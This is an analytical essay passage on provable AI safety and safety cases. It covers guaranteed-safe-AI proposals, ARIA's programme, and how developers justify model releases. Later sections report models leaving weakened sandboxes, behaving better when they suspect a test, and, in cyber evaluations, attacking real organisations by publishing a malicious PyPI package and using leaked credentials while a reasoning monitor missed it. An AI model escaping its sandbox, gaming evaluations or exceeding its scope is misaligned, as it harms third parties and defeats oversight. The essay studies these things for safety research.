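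They also argue that no other approach can guarantee control of AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation consistent with those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, some situation consistent with the axioms violates it, and a hostile AGI might bring that situation about.

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion follows only if the axioms describe the real system completely. Suppose the axioms state everything biologists know about viruses but leave open whether a certain sequence is infectious. The axioms are then consistent with the sequence being harmful and with it being harmless, and it may in fact be harmless. In that case, there is no proof of safety because biological knowledge is incomplete, not because the sequence is dangerous. For a digital computer, engineers can in principle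 write axioms that settle every question about its behaviour, but a proof may exist that nobody has found.

Tegmark and Omohundro have a better argument for wanting proofs, which is that an intelligent adversary can fake evidence of safety but cannot produce a valid proof of something false. This is a good reason to use proofs where they are available. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that parts of their plan do not exist yet. For example, engineers would need a way to describe a physical device as a computation and limit the error in that description, as well as sensors that provably detect every physically possible attempt at tampering.

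### What the guarantee is relative to

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has 17 authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and describes a whole family of designs. Each design has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The paper ranks the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
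|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

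A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can report how much of the range of possibilities it has covered so far. At level 9, it produces an upper bound on the true probability of failure, which holds if the world model is right.

The paper's specification requires the DNA machine to reject sequences that somebody could use to make pathogens or poisons, and to accept sequences useful for human health. The second requirement is needed because a machine that rejected every sequence would be safe but useless. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. An AI system then checks whether the risk from each sequence stays below a conservative limit.

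Building these components would take a great deal of work. The specification would have to say what counts as harm, over what period, and how much risk is acceptable. It would also have to address sequences that are dangerous only when skilled people use them, and sequences that vaccine researchers need. The world model would have to cover how cells read the sequence, what the resulting proteins do, how a virus containing them would spread, and what customers might do with the product. For each order, the verifier would have to prove that the probability of harm is below the limit or refuse the order.

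Even if all this worked, the proof would limit the probability of harm *according to the world model*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple way to allow for mistakes in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers *n* steps, the system should meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^*n*

If the machine handles 1,000 orders and the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong about each, the chance that it is right about all of them is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. Even if the proof is flawless, there could be a 10% chance that a harmful sequence gets through. Somebody also has to estimate ε, the chance of error on each order.

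### The biology that nobody has modelled

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a detailed criticism of both proposals. Dickson's most basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, while the proposals promise results about physical events. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers formally verified part of its landing computer's design, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

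Dickson then asked what a proof about DNA would involve. He argued that to predict precisely how a new virus affects people, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a human body for years of simulated time. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

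A simulation also needs to start from accurate data about the body. In 2024 researchers finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain is about a million times larger, so mapping it at the same level of detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes in a footnote that even perfect physics could not show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells, which people would have to infer from observations. Dickson objected that collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model.

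Omohundro replied that people can prove things about a system without simulating it. For example, physicists can show that a weight bouncing on an ideal spring never gains energy, and they don't need to calculate its path to do so. A similar shortcut for DNA would be a law that some large class of sequences can never cause disease. Physics has many laws of this kind, but biology has few rules without exceptions, so Omohundro's example does little to show that such a shortcut exists for DNA.

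Others pointed out that the proposals do not always require certainty and can accept a limit on the probability of harm. Dickson answered that a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would still be far too high, because a single failure could be disastrous. He also suspected that proving even a weak limit would take nearly as much biological detail as proving a strong one.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a popular software-testing library, made a more general objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks several papers claim too much for it, and compared the demand for provably harmless DNA to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that developers who use a world model still have to convince people that it matches the world, and would rather developers spent the time on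 threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or would not happen.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates this objection and argues that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model makes explicit. Threat modelling for a DNA machine also depends on beliefs about biology, and critics can find a missing route to infection more easily if the assumptions are written down. But a written model can still be incomplete, as Castle Bravo showed.

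The paper also argues that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans against people, accurate models of the relevant parts of the world must be possible. This argument is reasonable for an AI system that needs to predict events in detail, but weaker for pathogens, which evolution produces without any model. An attacker needs only one working sequence and might find it by trial and error, whereas the verifier has to be right about every sequence it approves.

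### Listening to the most worried plausible theory

A verifier might be able to put an upper limit on the probability of harm without knowing which biological theory is true. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally consistent with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member estimates, the true probability cannot be higher.

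Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues weight them. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule raises or lowers it according to how well the theory predicted the data. They then rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays in the plausible set *S* if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. For a proposed action *x*, the limit is

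P(harm | true theory, *x*) ≤ the largest value of P(harm | theory, *x*) in *S*

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, this holds for every action at every time with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose a customer orders a sequence and biologists have three theories about it:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm from the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
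| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The weighted average chance of harm is about 0.6%. Suppose each theory had a prior probability of at least 10% and the laboratory wants 95% confidence in the limit. Then δ is 0.05, and α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Theory C has 1% of the total probability, so it stays in the set, and the limit is 50%. A cautious machine would refuse the order. The laboratory could exclude theory C by setting α above 0.01, but its confidence in the limit would fall below 90%.

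The result assumes that the true theory is on the list and has a prior probability above zero. If every theory on the list omits the way a sequence causes disease, the guarantee does not apply. A longer list makes this less likely but increases the number of false alarms. With a million theories of equal prior probability, α would have to be below 0.05 × 10^-6, or one in 20 million. The machine would then have to take very improbable theories into account, and almost any sequence might be dangerous under one of them.

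Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a source that never changes. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm gives a safe upper limit on harm. But the theorem does not specify how much data is enough, so a laboratory could not tell whether it had enough.

Researchers tested the idea in a game in which a simulated agent chooses among ten options and the game "explodes" if a reward is too high, so the most tempting options are also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 choices each, varying α, which controls how cautious the safety check is. With α near zero, the check rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but also earned little. With α near one, the check rejected few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, the agent did about as well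 as it did with a check that used the average estimate of harm.

The game also shows why limiting the risk of each action is not enough. If every choice has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 choices is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. A DNA machine that handles thousands of orders would need a very low risk limit for each order.

Another difficulty is how the system learns about harm. Suppose it relies on doctors' reports of infections. The theories "this sequence makes people ill" and "doctors will report that this sequence makes people ill" make the same predictions as long as the reports are accurate, so data cannot distinguish between them. If someone falsifies the reports, the data will favour the wrong theory. With a small enough α, both theories will probably stay in the plausible set until the first falsification. The system could therefore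 try to avoid causing one, but only if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

Bengio and colleagues list other unsolved problems. Computers can only approximate the probabilities that the method needs, and the obvious tool for this is another neural network. An AI system that proposes actions might learn to exploit that network's mistakes.

### Checking outputs instead of weights

Hatfield-Dodds also objected that nobody can verify the weights of a large neural network. Current tools cannot handle even a model with a few billion weights, which is far larger than any network in the 2026 verification competition. Conclusions that did not account for rounding would be irrelevant.

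Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree about the weights. They expect that the powerful programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks. A network would learn to do a task, and then another AI system would extract the method and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. They argue that networks are successful because training can improve them in small steps, which is hard to do with ordinary programs. They see no reason why ordinary code should run a good method less well once a network has found it.

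Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code would match neural networks at what they do best. If it does not, companies will have a strong incentive to keep using the networks. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that an AI system may have to be as capable as an AGI before it can turn everything it knows into code. The method might then arrive too late to make the first AGI safe.

Verifying each output avoids this problem. A neural network that nobody understands could propose a DNA sequence along with a proof that the sequence is harmless, and a simple checker could verify the proof before the machine starts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes designs of this kind, and Bengio and colleagues propose checking each action just before the system takes it. The size of the network then doesn't matter, but proving that the sequence is harmless still requires the biological model that nobody has.

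### A machine that obeys a list

Omohundro responded to Dickson that critics had misunderstood the proposal. He and Tegmark wanted engineers to design machines that provably have particular properties, and were not claiming that formal methods could discover which DNA sequences are safe. A regulator would approve and digitally sign sequences, and a DNA synthesis machine would make only the signed ones. Its secure hardware would erase the keys the machine needs if it detected tampering.

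*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lists tasks that should be possible soon, including building a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This narrow guarantee is much more achievable than the 2023 paper's promise of designs that are "provably safe for humans".

Suppose the rule is that the machine must never make a sequence containing any run of 50 letters from a listed pathogen's genome. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible runs of that length. Nobody could test them all, but a programmer could prove that the comparison program catches every match. The proof doesn't require a model of the human body, because the rule concerns only which orders the program accepts, and biologists use their knowledge to compile the list.

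The rule rejects some harmless sequences because they share a run with a listed pathogen, including some that vaccine researchers need, and it accepts dangerous sequences that are not on the list. Requiring a signature is safer because the machine refuses new sequences by default, but reviewers then have to decide whether each one is safe. They would rely mostly on qualitative judgement, and the proof would ensure that the machine follows their decisions.

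Omohundro compared this with building bridges. Engineers have detailed design rules, and an AI system could supply a proof that its bridge design follows them. Another critic replied that these rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stay up. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still build in a fatal weakness. An attacker could similarly look for a harmful sequence that the DNA rules allow. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering rules would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He wanted proofs to cover every action available to a specified class of attackers, but engineers would again need an accurate model of the world to list those actions.

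Dickson also pointed out that, even in the narrow version, a buyer or inspector has to know that the actual machine matches the one the proof describes. A manufacturer could make a mistake or add a hidden component, so somebody would have to inspect the hardware repeatedly. According to Omohundro, anyone can already buy a DNA synthesis machine without such controls for a few thousand dollars. A provably compliant machine would do little to stop a terrorist while uncontrolled machines remain on sale, and only governments can take them off the market.

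### ARIA's attempt to build it

The British research agency ARIA put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI to find out whether guarantees of this kind could work in practice. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, was joint lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), described a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another system's actions and keep that system within agreed limits.

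The programme had three strands, each intended to refute a common argument against the idea:

- *Scaffolding* would answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Researchers would build tools to help experts model systems such as power grids and epidemics.
- *Machine learning* would answer the claim that provably safe AI could not compete. Researchers would train a controller for a complex system, in simulation, that had proved limits on risk and also worked better than controllers without them.
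- *Applications* would answer the claim that nobody would use such systems, by getting an organisation to run one.

Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He also hoped to change international politics. If the major powers believed that AI with guarantees could defend humanity against rogue AI within 15 years, while delivering more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI, they might agree to use superhuman AI only inside such systems. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theory model, cooperation is then a rational choice.

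In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand and moved the £18 million budgeted for it to developing tools. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, she gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, and the major powers had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time. Spending £18 million on adapting models for this work was presumably less useful when general-purpose models were already improving so quickly.

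The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is funding tools that let large numbers of AI agents build formal models and proofs together and help people check the specifications. Ammann cites the HACMS helicopter as evidence that verified software can withstand attack. Later projects may cover hardware, energy, transport and medical devices.

Ammann is cautious on some of the points that critics raised. The plan lists as an open problem how outsiders can know that a proof describes the system in front of them, which Dickson raised about the DNA machine. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics, Ammann suggests researchers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. A biological model that passed would not contradict itself, but it could still be wrong about which viruses infect people. The plan's 39 possible applications, which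 Ammann presents only as examples, do not include DNA synthesis.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand instead of completing the test that Dalrymple had planned, so the claim that provably safe AI cannot compete remains untested. Neither of ARIA's reasons was that researchers had tried to build a gatekeeper and found it impossible. The lack of an international agreement is a political obstacle, which would exist even if the technology worked perfectly. But the programme has not demonstrated a gatekeeper, and progress in verifying software is only weak evidence that one is feasible.

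The turn to cybersecurity fits the critics' view of where proofs work best, since engineers can describe a program and a processor exactly, unlike a human body. Ammann says the programme is starting there because AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous and the field offers unusually good prospects for progress, so the choice does not mean that ARIA has given up on physical systems. The programme runs until the end of 2027. A controller that kept a real electricity grid within a proved limit on risk would test the original idea much better than more verified software would, because the proof would depend on a model of weather, ageing equipment and human behaviour.

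## How AI developers justify release decisions today

Companies release frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, although nobody has yet proved a limit on the harm these models could do. They justify the decision with tests, outside evaluations, safeguards against misuse and a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. This argument is a safety case, which other industries have used for decades, or something close to one.

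### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has three parts. The claim is what the writers want readers to accept, the evidence is what they have found, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the drug pump, the claim might be that no patient will receive more than 10 ml between resets. The evidence would include the proof about the controller and calibration records for the sensor. The argument would be that the proof shows the recorded volume stays within a limit, and the calibration records show how far the delivered volume can exceed the recorded volume. A proof can be part of a safety case, but somebody still has to judge whether the other evidence and the argument are good enough.

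Safety cases became well known through offshore oil. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that each operator be required to identify the hazards of its own installation and explain to a regulator how it controlled them. Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992. Its armed forces also came to require safety cases for aircraft.

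In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft's contractors and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, reported in 2009 that they had missed the danger because nearly everyone assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems, the main contractor, had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified".

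Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this kind of failure. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby responded to this problem with *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal they began publishing in 2020. It keeps the safety case but requires its writers to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false or a step in the argument might not follow, and to answer each one in the document. The writers should stop only when they know of no remaining doubt that could change the decision.

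Bloomfield and Rushby also want writers to ask how well the evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. For example, a borehole that finds no dangerous layer is consistent with safe ground, but it should reassure an engineer only a little if boreholes usually miss such layers.

This is a good answer to Leveson if the people looking for defeaters want to find them. But the Nimrod's safety case already had a place to record unresolved hazards, and the aircraft kept flying with many still unresolved.

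### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organised much like a safety case. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, which means that a model has goals or habits its developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, among them:

- Models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
- The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
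- Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely".
- If such misalignment does exist, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe.
- The company's analysis of what could go wrong is sufficient.

Anthropic bases its claim that severe unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" on four other claims. Experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how the company trained these models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims. This is reasonable if they are fairly independent, but much less so if they share a weakness, such as a reliance on how models behave when people are studying them. Nobody can calculate whether the four claims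 together justify the conclusion, because they are stated in words instead of numbers.

Anthropic lists some defeaters, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities and behaviour might change suddenly as they grow. The company also had Claude review the assessment, which may catch mistakes but is hardly an independent check on whether Claude is safe.

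Google DeepMind has relied more on showing that its models are unable to do certain kinds of harm. In 2025 its researchers published 16 tests of whether a model can evade supervision and how well it understands its own situation. They argued that a model too weak at these tasks could not cause severe harm by scheming against its developers. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which is no longer its leading model, the company concluded that the model had not reached any of the critical levels of ability that would call for stronger precautions. However, the model passed some tests of understanding its own situation that earlier models had failed.

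An argument from inability doesn't require anyone to trust the model's intentions, as long as the model isn't hiding what it can do. But it stops working once models become capable enough. Anthropic's argument can still work after that because it also depends on what its models tend to do and on whether monitoring would catch harmful behavior, though both are harder to establish than inability.

### From 3.1% to "low"

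On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply to use Mythos.

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested the model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that the company had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anyone with the same models and scenarios could repeat these measurements. They are strong evidence that Mythos 5.2 leaves this kind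 of sandbox much less often than Mythos 5 did.

Anthropic also rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as "low". This is a qualitative judgement, and no formula connects it to the 3.1%. The ratings of earlier models show this. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that gave the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "low", because the full assessment put it at "very low". By September, when the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic had raised its rating to "low" because incidents during testing had made it less certain. Mythos 5.2 kept that rating, so it is rated worse than Mythos 5 originally was, even though its rate of leaving the sandbox was 92% lower.

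This is consistent, because a rating should reflect both what the evidence shows and how much the company trusts that evidence. But it means outsiders can't work out the rating from the published results.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about all of Anthropic's risk categories. He calls the ratings "a function of vibes", although he thinks they usually lead to good decisions and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low. In one biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, but no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it.

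Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about whether the model had crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. The research organisation METR (2026) had evaluated an early version and thought the model probably could not fully automate such research, but was uncertain. In a separate study, METR estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. Mowshowitz thought this was enough to cross the threshold, but Anthropic did not. More measurements might not settle the disagreement, because the two also disagree about how much acceleration should count.

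METR's evaluation gives readers an outside view that is only partly independent of Anthropic. METR received no payment and approved the final text of its summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary first.

### A model that suspects a test

The 3.1% would be better evidence if the model behaved the same whether or not it thought it was being tested. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In 96% of cases in an alignment test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version considered that it might be in such a test.

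Let *s* be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test. Let *t* be its rate of misbehaviour in those scenarios, and *u* its rate in the others. The rate that testers observe is

*r* = *s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 90% of the sandbox scenarios and never misbehaved in those. It must then have misbehaved in 31% of the rest to produce the overall rate of 3.1%. If suspicion made no difference, the rate would be 3.1% in both groups. The overall rate is consistent with either possibility, but the first would suggest that the model misbehaves much more often in real use, where it should have less reason to suspect a test.

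Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic told an earlier Claude model to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. The model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

Soon after the November release, an outside researcher tried something similar with Fable 5.2, using a task that gave it an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes the work as very tentative. It took a couple of days, the comparison used only one environment, and cheating on a task is different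 from leaving a sandbox. Still, the results suggest that Fable 5.2's good behaviour may depend more than Fable 5.1's on whether it expects someone to be checking.

Anthropic has looked for the same effect by having investigators review transcripts of automated behaviour tests with tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, they linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how that awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how much to adjust the 3.1%.

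XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the British testers and Anthropic have also differed over whether newer models behave better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they are more aware of being tested. Both explanations may be partly right. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, awareness of testing is a defeater that Anthropic has recorded but not yet answered.

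### A simulation connected to the internet

Developers sometimes test a model's hacking skills by asking it to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. They switch off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks to find out what the model can do. They argue that this is safe because the test network has no connection to the internet, so the model can't reach anyone else's computers and its attacks can't hurt anyone.

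In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and confirmed a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed.

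The models in Anthropic's tests could reach the internet without breaking out, because the connection was open even though their instructions stated that they had no access. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the outside partner that built the tests, in an explanation quoted by Willison (2026). The argument for safety was valid, but its first premise was false, as it was for the drug pump with the faulty sensor.

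Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to get an email address, but signing up required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free email service and opened an account on PyPI, the public library from which people install most Python software. It uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

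Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that the internet was part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with different evidence about whether the systems were real. Stronger signs that they were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

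Another model, an internal research system, stopped as soon as it identified its target as real. But it carried on in most reruns, so the first result may have been luck.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents mainly as a problem with the companies that supply tests, since one partner had built all four tests. Better isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, but poor isolation doesn't explain all of the behaviour. AISI ran its own hacking tests of Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

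One of Anthropic's newer monitors reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or reckless behaviour. When the company tried it on the Mythos 5 transcript, it missed the attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The same false belief had made the model less cautious, so a safety case that counted the model's caution and the monitor as independent protections would have greatly overstated their combined reliability. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour.

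Anthropic's checks before release had not indicated misalignment this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted scope, but it has since built one. In that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means for real systems, because the exercise is a simulation and the newer models acted only after stating that it was.

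This shows that Anthropic knew less about Mythos 5 than it thought. Its June rating of the model's overall risk as "very low" may still have been justified, since that rating concerned much worse outcomes.

### What the law and campaigners ask for

Companies choose most of these standards themselves, but governments and campaigners want to help decide what counts as safe enough. Their proposals differ most in who has to show whether a system is safe.

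The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, adds detail by requiring developers who sign it to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, then justify to the European Commission's AI Office why each model meets that standard. The Next Web reported that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

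These powers may not apply to every danger. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers tests like the ones that went wrong in 2026. Companies also don't have to report an incident until they know about it, and Anthropic didn't find one from January until August.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the legal burden of proof would fall on the government. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would revise a part that would have overridden some state laws.

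In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". This would put the burden of proof on those who want to develop it.

| Standard | Who has to make the case | What happens if nobody can settle whether it is safe |
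|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | The developer, to the Commission | The developer may release the model if it can justify the risk as acceptable, but the Commission can intervene |
| Leaked US bill | The government, to a court | The model stays available |
| Superintelligence statement | Those who want to build it, to scientists and the public | Nobody may build it |

The last column matters most for a model that recognises tests. If such a model behaved well in every test, a government would have very little evidence of imminent danger to present in court. Under the superintelligence statement, uncertainty about the model's safety would be a reason not to proceed. But the statement covers only superintelligence, while the other two standards apply to models companies are already releasing.

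None of the three requires a mathematical proof or a quantitative guarantee of the kind ARIA set out to develop. The superintelligence statement is the most demanding, but scientists can reach a consensus without a proof, as physicists did about the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They might also reject a proof if they doubted the world model it relied on. The statement does not specify which scientists count or how many must agree, so someone would have to judge that too.
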